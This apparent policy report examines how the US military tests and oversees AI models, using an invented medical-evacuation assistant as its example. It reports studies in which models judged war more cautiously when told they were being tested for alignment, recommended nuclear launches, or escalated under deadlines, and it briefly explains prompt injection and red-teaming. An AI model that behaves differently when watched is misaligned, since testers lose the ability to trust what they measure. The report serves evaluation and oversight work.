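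Outsiders can now check less. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and other members of Congress complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also cited GAO's finding that, after the contractors left, the staff who oversee individual programs lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. According to Defense News, DOT&E had by May missed the deadline for a report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected its work.

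According to KJZZ, a second GAO review, published in October 2026, found that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The division helps educate programs about the Pentagon's AI guidelines, so its vacancies don't show how many people CDAO has to test models.

For the same review, GAO asked ten officials about ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after fielding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to describe the department as a whole. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and oversight but had not carried them out by 22 October.

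### The case for speed and the case against

Hegseth summed up the government's position in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He means that slow purchases also endanger soldiers, who must keep fighting with older equipment while the enemy improves. The war in Ukraine lends this argument some support. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Drones that took years to pass their tests might be obsolete by the time soldiers received them.

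In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to AI and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. This claim is harder to assess in general, because an imperfectly aligned program for sorting spare parts may be well worth having, while an evacuation assistant that sends helicopters to the wrong village may be worse than none. Deciding whether a particular system is worth using requires measuring both the system and the method it would replace.

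The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up the robotics command, accept that they need evidence but propose to get it differently. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems to expand. Such trials can be more realistic than laboratory tests, and they quickly eliminate products that soldiers can't use.

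Exercises are much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose an exercise includes 50 casualty reports, and an assistant makes a harmful error in one draft out of 100. It has a 60 percent chance of finishing the exercise without an error, in which case it would look perfect. Combat would eventually expose the fault, but only after it had hurt people. Somebody would also have to trace each failed evacuation back to the draft, which is difficult in a war.

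Critics mainly worry that the department is adopting systems faster while reducing the number of people who check them. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The remaining staff each cover more programs, including some in fields they don't know. A new model every few months would add to their work even if the number of programs stayed the same.

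In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Defense Department involve testers earlier, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. These steps could shorten a program by catching faults while they are cheap to fix. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office. Early and repeated testing requires more testers at the start, but the department had recently let many of its testers go.

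### Who approves, and on what evidence, in Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI in general, from design to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for its use of AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval, up to ministers in the most serious cases. No equivalent American rule sends risky AI projects to elected politicians, although some autonomous weapons go to very senior officials for review under Directive 3000.09.

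British projects must also make a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and environment. MIL-STD-882E instead prescribes tasks for each level of rigour. In British activities that endanger life, a named senior commander called a duty holder is personally accountable for the risk.

A safety case suits generative models better in one respect, because missing evidence weakens the case whatever the reason, and the developer can't excuse the gap by pointing out that no approved procedure exists. But a safety case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.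 Someone independent has to read the case and look for what was overlooked.

Each NATO country decides on its own AI systems and its own evidence, and no NATO office approves those systems. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for responsible use, including reliability, traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. They later created a Data and AI Review Board to help apply the principles, and their revised 2024 strategy called for a shared network of test facilities. Separate national decisions cause practical difficulty when allies work together. For example, a British helicopter crew might act on a request drafted by an American AI assistant, even though no British duty holder has seen the safety judgement on that assistant.

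A British safety case for the invented evacuation assistant might claim that its drafts are safe to use when a trained operator checks them against English radio reports that describe one casualty and give a grid reference. The duty holder could refuse to let a unit use it for mass-casualty reports, or for callers who speak through an interpreter, until someone had tested those uses too. The claim would also need to identify the assistant's standing instructions and the documents it retrieves.

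## Why the same model behaves differently from prompt to prompt

The hypothetical evacuation assistant can produce different drafts from the same model when its standing instructions or documents change. Its drafts can also differ when the prompt is identical, because the software picks words partly at random and may round its arithmetic differently between runs. Engineers can remove most of the differences between runs of the same prompt by fixing the configuration, but they can't control how callers word their reports, which can also change the drafts.

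### How temperature affects the choice of words

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token a score, and the surrounding software converts these scores into probabilities, which it uses to draw a token at random. A token with score s has probability e^(s/T) divided by the sum of that expression over all possible tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is.

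Suppose the assistant has reached the priority field of a request. These invented probabilities show how temperature changes the odds for the same report:

| Temperature | Urgent | Priority | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | under 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

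Each chosen token influences the ones after it, so an early difference can affect the rest of the text. If the software draws "routine", the model may then describe the wound in milder terms. The draft would then be internally consistent, making the error harder for the operator to notice.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores can still change slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

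*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. The company found that the main cause is the server's workload, although engineers often blame parallel processors that finish at unpredictable times. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

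Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference was harmless, but it would not be harmless if the model had two grid references that it rated almost equally likely. A short output, such as an evacuation request, might end before any difference appeared, though with another prompt the first near-tie could come much earlier.

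When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the software down. On one processor with a smaller model, answering 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, another program that runs language models, compared with 61.5 percent for the Thinking Machines version.

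The evacuation headquarters could tolerate the slower software, because its worst surge brings 40 reports in ten minutes, a tiny load even for a server that runs a much larger model. But it would have to run its own server or persuade the supplier to use that software. It would also have to keep the same hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can change the output even at temperature 0. The effect was strongest in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference in an early step can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Moving the assistant to a backup data centre could therefore alter its drafts.

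### Wording, typing errors and layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt layout affects accuracy well before the current models appeared. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tested several models on 53 tasks, with ten random layouts for each task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Using larger models or adding worked examples to the prompt did not eliminate the problem.

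Newer commercial models are less sensitive to layout but still lose accuracy when the words contain errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded the worst result for each type of alteration. Word-level errors, such as typos and wrongly split words, reduced accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Stray spaces, quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt reduced it by 1.9 points for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. Rephrasing the question lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Asking Claude to reason step by step, however, reduced its average loss under three kinds of word-level error only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

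Typos only approximate the errors in the evacuation assistant's input. Speech-recognition software usually produces correctly spelled words even when they are the wrong ones, so "power lines" might become "our lines", which is harder to recognise as an error than "powr lines".

An average can also conceal how unreliable individual answers are. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half wrongly in every wording, while another answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both score 50 percent, but only with the consistent model does one passed test predict the result for other wordings of that question. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the total variance in correctness:

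total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

The share that comes from wording is 0 for the consistent model and 1 for the other. Romanou and colleagues put it at more than a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open models. They ran each prompt once, so some of that share may be random variation between runs.

Disturbances can also compound. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, some pairs of disturbances reduced accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either did alone. Testers who adapt combinatorial testing to prompts should therefore test disturbances together, such as engine noise and a report that gives two grid references.

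Some answers withstand rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when rain starts. Across 262 rephrased questions, the researchers detected no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices, though they caution that other rewordings might have an effect. By contrast, a forum post, *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior*, reports that surface changes moved three models from no violations to violations in 70 to 88 percent of trials. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so a program can't rely on a figure from another study.

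*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with better average performance were also more stable when their style changed. Improving the assistant's standing instructions might therefore make it more accurate and more consistent. Testers would still need to look for bad cases, because *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that even strong models can do much worse with certain wordings, which are often hard to predict.

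### Order, length and retrieved documents

The material around a question can also change the answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the choice and order of worked examples among the known influences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the answer options had a mixed effect. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and shuffled the options each time. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose each of the five positions between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected if position made no difference. In arms-control questions with two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65 percent of the time.

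Facts that a test designer might treat as background, such as a deadline, can greatly change how a model behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 seemed reliably restrained in simulated nuclear crises without a deadline, so tests limited to those scenarios would have missed how it behaved under one. When the researchers imposed a deadline and the model faced imminent defeat, it escalated sharply, in one game as far as strategic nuclear war.

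Retrieved documents also cause variation because they can change even when nobody edits the prompt's wording. Suppose the evacuation assistant's retrieval software supplies the ten closest matches for a spoken village name. If somebody adds a new village to the list, the correct village may drop to eleventh place and never reach the model. Supplying 50 matches would make that less likely but would lengthen the prompt and give the model more wrong names to copy. If the prompt also includes earlier reports from the same conversation, a hazard at one landing site may turn up in the request for another.

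Jensen and colleagues tested models without standing instructions, documents or tools. They recommend evaluating each fielded system separately because these additions may change how the model behaves. For the evacuation assistant, testers could vary the number and order of retrieved villages while keeping the caller's words the same. They could also compare the model's responses in a new conversation with those in one that already contains 20 reports.

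### One sentence in the instructions

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to prompts for 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to produce 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the added sentence and ten times without it.

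The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. The study doesn't show that any model was deceiving its testers, and the scenario was highly simplified. But a military that announces a safety test in the prompt may measure behaviour that it won't see in service.

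An instruction that looks redundant can also have a large effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a fictional nuclear power in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the nation was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 percent. When the added instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

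Five of the nine models in the study recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language, so the effect isn't universal. Even so, a program office should treat an edit to the standing instructions as a change to the system, and coalition forces should not assume that tests in English cover prompts in other languages.

### Inconsistent advice in crisis simulations

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, examined how much a model's advice varies when the prompt stays the same. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the American president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. In each simulation they collected 20 answers at temperature 1 and compared every pair, using a score that runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones.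 They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded that threshold.

One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 on a measure of how much two answers differ. One answer was to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now, while the other was to spend $200 million on automated defences and authorise non-lethal force. The score does not measure whether an answer is reasonable, so both might be, but a staff officer who asked once would have seen only one of them.

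The researchers also reworded the prompt at temperature 0. Rewording that preserved the meaning caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at temperature 0.2 in most of the models they compared, and much less than sampling at temperature 1. In the abstract, they emphasize that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but the larger effects came from prompts that also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised.

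In the more recent nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues ran every prompt five times at temperature 1. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and the rate ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers reshuffled the options between runs, so the changes in order may explain a small part of the disagreement.

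By contrast, the five answers agreed 99 percent of the time on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and the answer was nearly always no. The evacuation assistant might similarly copy a clearly spoken grid reference the same way every time but vary in whether it classes a casualty as urgent, so testers should report consistency separately for each field.

These results also don't apply to a smaller model. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, found that leading commercial models scored above 0.65 for quality even in highly complex scenarios, while small models designed for field devices scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest scenarios. A headquarters that switches to a small local model when its network fails would need to test that model separately.

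### What a fixed configuration restores

A program can restore some of the assumptions behind conventional test coverage if it keeps the same model version, settings, standing instructions, hardware, retrieval software and documents for that software to search.

| Assumption | Why it fails | Does fixing the configuration restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Random sampling and changing batch sizes | Yes, for an identical whole prompt, if the server also adds numbers in a fixed order |
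| The tested software is the software in service | A supplier can replace the model, and staff can edit instructions or documents | Yes, while everything stays fixed |
| Similar inputs get similar treatment | A typo or an extra sentence can change the answer | No |
| Executing all the code exercises all the decisions | Nearly every prompt runs the same code | No |
| Each test has a known correct result | Several wordings may be right, and experts may disagree | No |

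Under the evacuation headquarters' stop rule, testers try to reproduce a fault before restarting the assistant. Restoring the whole prompt and the original configuration is worth the effort because it lets them replay the faulty draft exactly and check whether a repair changes it. Without them, a fault that occurs once in 50 runs could seem to have disappeared.

Hosted models make this harder because a supplier can change a model without notice. Chupilkin therefore recorded the model, the hosting company and the time with every answer. If the model changes, such a record helps testers work out which results they can still rely on.

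Even if an assistant always gives the same response to the same prompt, tests show only how it responds to the prompts they include. The next caller will describe a different wound in different words, and fixing the configuration doesn't make the assistant's response to that report any easier to predict from the tests.

### Repeatable output can still be wrong

Suppose a caller's phrasing leads the assistant to give "urgent" a probability of 55 percent and "routine" 45 percent, and the casualty is in fact routine. At temperature 1, the assistant gets the priority wrong in 55 percent of runs. At temperature 0, it gets it wrong every time. If "routine" had the higher probability, temperature 0 would remove the error. A lower temperature makes the model's most probable answer more frequent, whether or not it is right.

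In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues conclude that stable answers are not inherently safe.

Some randomness can serve as a warning. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research in which inconsistent answers helped detect hallucinations. If the evacuation assistant drafted the request above five times at temperature 1, at least two drafts would give different priorities about 93 percent of the time, and the screen could alert the operator. The check works badly when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. If it gave "urgent" a probability of 98 percent, all five drafts would contain the same error about 90 percent of the time. Program offices could use repeated drafts to find doubtful cases, but they shouldn't treat agreement as proof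 of accuracy.

### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Code coverage is nearly useless for a language model, so researchers have looked for a substitute inside neural networks, which include language models. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which calculates a number from the numbers it receives. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

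Neuron coverage has some appeal as a test measure because it varies with the inputs in a way code coverage often doesn't. In *DeepXplore*, a full set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58 to 84 percent of the neurons in three networks. A tester could take this as a sign that parts of each network remained untested.

But high neuron coverage can be very easy to reach in other networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. It also reports its own finding that faulty behaviour remained in unusual cases after coverage had reached 100 percent. Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neurons, so tests that activate two neurons separately can miss a failure that occurs only when both are active together.

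Researchers responded with finer measures. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Finer measures are harder to satisfy but not necessarily better at finding faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that tests guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than a method that uses the network's mathematics to search directly for inputs that cause errors. The coverage-guided tests were also less useful for making the networks more robust.

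Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023, has problems with its basic logic. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that adding tests can lower the score and that the result depends on the order of the tests. An acceptance official could not use such a score as a pass mark, because two teams that ran the same tests in different orders might report different coverage.

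Neurons also lack the connection to requirements that makes code coverage useful. Engineers can usually find out why a line of code never ran, but seldom why a neuron stayed inactive. If testers learned that 3 percent of the evacuation assistant's neurons had stayed inactive, they still wouldn't know whether to try a different accent, a longer report or a casualty in a minefield. If the supplier kept the model's internals secret, testers couldn't even count the inactive neurons.

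## Building and scoring a test set for prompts and missions

Testers need to measure coverage of the situations in which people will use an assistant, because code coverage and neuron coverage don't show which reports it can handle. They have to list those situations, choose which ones to test, turn them into prompts and decide what counts as a failure. The example is again the evacuation assistant, which is invented, as are all its figures.

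### The operational profile

An operational profile describes the situations a system will meet in service and how often each occurs. The evacuation headquarters could compile one from a month of recorded reports. Suppose it groups the reports by number of casualties, and testers measure the assistant's harmful errors separately for each group:

| Casualties in the report | Share of all reports | Harmful errors per 10,000 drafts in this group | Harmful errors this group adds to 10,000 reports of all kinds |
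|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Two | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Three or four | 8% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Five or more | 2% | 300 | 6.0 |

The last column adds up to ten harmful errors in 10,000 reports, or one in 1,000. Reports of five or more casualties are rare but account for 60 percent of the errors. If testers had used only single-casualty reports, they would have estimated a fifth of the true rate. If they had used equal numbers from each group without weighting the results by each group's share of reports, they would have estimated about eight times the true rate.

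A profile compiled in one month may be wrong the next. If an enemy offensive raised the share of large groups from 2 to 6 percent and lowered the share of single casualties by the same amount, the overall error rate would more than double even though the assistant had not changed. Testers who have a separate error rate for each category can recalculate the overall rate without repeating the tests. A program with no war records would have to build the profile from exercises and planning scenarios, and should tell the acceptance official which shares are guesses.

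### Choosing combinations of factors

The number of casualties is only one factor that could affect a draft. Medics, pilots and radio operators should help to list the others, because a programmer may not know that callers often correct a grid reference halfway through a report. The headquarters might settle on eight factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Open ground, forest, mountain, town |
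| Radio quality | Clear, engine noise, gunfire, gaps in the signal |
| Number of casualties | One, two, three or four, five or more |
| Location | One grid reference, two grid references, a unique village name, a name that several villages share |
| Medical urgency | Clearly urgent, clearly routine, borderline, worsening during the call |
| Hazards | Not mentioned, explicitly none, one, several |
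| Caller | Medic, other soldier, ally speaking English as a second language, interpreter |
| Earlier conversation | None, an unrelated report, a report from the same village, a report that this one corrects |

Eight factors with four levels each have 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. If each report took one minute to record, actors would have to work day and night for more than six weeks to record them all. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair or triple of levels instead of every full combination. The eight factors form 28 pairs with 16 combinations of levels each, or 448 in total, and 56 triples with 64 combinations each, or 3,584 in total.

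Every test includes one level of each factor, so it covers 28 of the 448 pairs and 56 of the 3,584 triples. Covering all the pairs takes more than 16 tests (448/28), and covering all the triples takes more than 64 (3,584/56). Sixteen tests could cover every pair only if no pair were repeated, and each level would then appear in exactly four tests. The first test would share its terrain with three others, its radio quality with three others, and so on across the eight factors, for a total of 24 matches. With only 15 other tests, at least one would match the first on two factors and so repeat a pair. A similar argument rules out 64 tests for triples.

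NIST notes that the smallest size of such a design is generally unknown, so testers use the best designs mathematicians have found. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a design of 24 tests that covers all pairs for 12 factors with four levels each. The headquarters could use this design and ignore four of its 12 columns.

Their results also yield a design for triples. Twelve tests can cover all triples for eight factors with two levels each. To use these tests for four-level factors, the headquarters would label the levels 00, 01, 10 and 11. One copy of the 12-test design sets the first digit of every factor's level, and another copy sets the second. Combining each test in one copy with each test in the other gives 12 × 12 = 144 tests, which cover every triple. At most 144 tests are needed, and a computer search might find a smaller design.

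| Goal | Combinations to cover | Simple minimum | Workable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 448 | 16 | 24 tests |
| All triples | 3,584 | 64 | 144 tests or fewer |
| All eight factors together | 65,536 | 65,536 | None |

These designs are most useful for rare combinations. If 3 percent of reports came through an interpreter and 2 percent involved five or more casualties, and the two were independent, about six reports in 10,000 would have both. A random sample of 500 reports would have only a 26 percent chance of including at least one. The 24-test design always includes one, though it covers at most 1,344 of the 3,584 triples.

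When a test fails, any of the 28 pairs in it could be responsible. To find the cause, testers can change one factor at a time and see when the failure disappears.

The evidence that few failures depend on many conditions comes from conventional software, so testing every pair of conditions does not show that a language model is safe. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes combinatorial testing as promising for machine learning but leaves its application to language models to future work. The levels chosen for a condition can also be too broad. For example, "five or more casualties" groups a damaged vehicle with a collapsed barracks.

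### Wordings and repeated runs

Each row of the design describes a situation that callers could report in many ways. The headquarters might ask ten people to describe each situation in their own words over a radio. It could then run the assistant five times on each recording. The pair design would produce 24 × 10 × 5 = 1,200 drafts, and the triple design 7,200.

New wordings are usually more informative than repeated runs. If the assistant fails on a fifth of the ways to describe a situation, ten wordings have an 89 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. If the assistant either always fails or never fails on a given wording, fifty runs of that wording have only a 20 percent chance. Repeated runs are useful when the drafts vary at random, but they add nothing if the configuration makes every run identical. In either case, 1,200 drafts from 24 situations are much weaker evidence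 than drafts from 1,200 different situations.

Language models can reword a prompt with little effort, but someone has to check that each version still describes the same situation. A paraphrase that turns "he can't feel his legs" into "his legs hurt" changes the medical facts. Written paraphrases also tend to be tidier than speech, so testers should include recordings of callers hesitating, repeating themselves and using slang.

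Chandrasekaran, Mayer and colleagues, mostly from Virginia Tech, recommend similar checks in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (2025). They suggest giving a model the same document several times to see whether it extracts the same information each time, and adding likely misspellings or stray spaces to a command to see whether the model misinterprets it.

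### Tests without a single right answer

When a drafting task has no single correct answer, testers can change the input report in a known way and check how the draft changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

| Change to the report | Required result |
|---|---|
| The casualty has a different surname | Location, priority and hazards stay the same |
| The easting is 100 units of ten metres higher | The pickup point moves one kilometre east |
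| The caller adds that heavy bleeding has restarted | The priority stays the same or rises |
| The caller mentions one more hazard | The draft includes it and keeps the others |
| The caller lists the hazards in a different order | The draft contains the same hazards |

Software can generate and check thousands of these pairs without a medic marking each one, though medics have to decide beforehand which details are irrelevant. For example, a casualty's surname should never affect the priority, but their age might.

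Random variation can make these tests misleading. If the assistant marks a casualty urgent in 90 percent of runs whatever the surname, one run of each version will still give different results 18 percent of the time. Testers therefore have to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each priority appears. Chandrasekaran and colleagues likewise note that testers assessing fairness may need many examples to establish a pattern of discrimination.

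An assistant that marked every casualty as routine would pass both the surname test and the bleeding test, so testers also need some reports with agreed answers, including reports of casualties who are plainly urgent.

### Hostile inputs

An operational profile describes how often situations occur naturally, but an enemy chooses which inputs to send. A misleading report that occurs by accident once in a million reports would hardly affect the estimated error rate, even though an enemy who discovered it could send it every hour.

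The Department of Defense's AI test manual requires testing with attacks that include interrogation (questioning a system to obtain information), extraction (retrieving particular data from it), corrupted data and manipulated inputs. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as information. The evacuation assistant could receive such text by radio or through the list of place names.

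Testers should report the results of these attacks separately from the ordinary error rate. If they added 100 attacks to 10,000 normal reports, the combined error rate would depend mainly on how many attacks they happened to include. A useful report would list which attacks succeeded, what access and effort each required, and whether an operator could have noticed.

### The military medicine pilot

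In the best-known Pentagon test of language models for medical work, people also deliberately tried to make the systems fail, a method called "red-teaming." CDAO ran the test in the autumn of 2024 and announced the results in January 2025. Defense One (2025) reported that the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence conducted it, with help from the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's health record systems.

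More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the health agency, the military's medical university and the services. They compared three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, the participants were volunteers who simulated realistic conversations about fictional patients. The organisers concealed the models' names to prevent bias.

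The participants produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some biases related to demographics, but disclosed little else. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) said the findings would help shape policy. CDAO also planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still called the study unpublished.

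The exercise shows that people with medical knowledge can find many apparent faults in popular models, which is a good reason to include medics in testing. But the published figures don't show how often the models failed. If each of 200 participants had tried 20 prompts, 800 findings would amount to one for every five prompts, but only one for every 50 if each had tried 200. The public accounts also contain no ranking of the findings by severity and no indication of which model did worst.

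More information is available about a civilian exercise with ChatGPT. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event where each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist, and prepared clinical notes let participants ask complex questions quickly. The organisers kept the prompts and people's annotations of the answers, so others could calculate a rate. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later review, reports that 20.1 percent of the responses were inappropriate and that hallucinations accounted for about half of these. This doesn't estimate the error rate in normal use, because the participants were trying to cause errors.

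### Who may see the test cases

The benchmark datasets that CDAO planned could help to compare vendors, but a developer that has seen a test can prepare its model for it. The Department of Defense's AI test manual therefore distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it, and nobody may use it to judge operational performance | Developers and testers |
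| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model on the same cases | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | Testers only |

The independent test dataset must not share any case with the other three datasets. It must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. It must also include both familiar and new kinds of case. Testers may use real data, artificial data or a mixture. The program appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers maintain and withhold the dataset, which should grow over time according to a plan set in advance.

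These rules leave some difficulties unresolved for generative models. If a supplier doesn't disclose its model's training data, testers can't prove that the data excluded an old casualty report. Testers can avoid this problem by recording new reports after the supplier has fixed the model version.

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, testing sends the supplier every prompt. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping or training on those prompts, or the program should run the final tests on a government server. Testers also use up the test set if they return each failed case to the developer. They can instead describe the fault in general terms, or release the case and replace it with a new one.

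### Measuring whether the test set is adequate

A Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to define their own criteria for whether a test set is adequate, and gives two examples. One is diversity, meaning how similar or dissimilar the test cases are to the training data. The other is whether the test data includes the combinations of features that occur in real operations. The manual doesn't set a minimum score for either.

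The headquarters could apply the test of combinations to its eight factors. Suppose last month's reports contained 400 of the 448 pairs of levels, and a proposed test set contains 380 of those 400. The test set then covers 95 percent of the pairs that occurred in service, and testers can list the 20 missing pairs and write cases for them. They could also weight each pair by its frequency and possible harm, so that omitting a pair that occurs daily lowers the score more than omitting a pair that occurred once.

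CODEX, a program from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center project, makes this sort of comparison. It shows which combinations a dataset contains and how well a model performs on each. In the project's experiments, performance varied more on test samples with combinations absent from the training data than on samples with combinations it contained. Parts of CODEX's code began as a proof of concept for Project Maven.

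That result supports the manual's focus on diversity, but measuring how much a test set differs from the training data requires access to that data. For most commercial language models, a program office would have only the data it used for fine-tuning, which is further training on the buyer's own examples. If it did no fine-tuning, it could measure how well its tests match operations but not how much they differ from the training data.

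### Public benchmarks and vendors' own tests

A public benchmark scores many models on the same questions, which can help a program office choose which models to try. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually leave out the context in which people will use the model, stay the same for years and become less useful over time. A model could do well on a benchmark of general medical questions and still confuse two villages with the same name.

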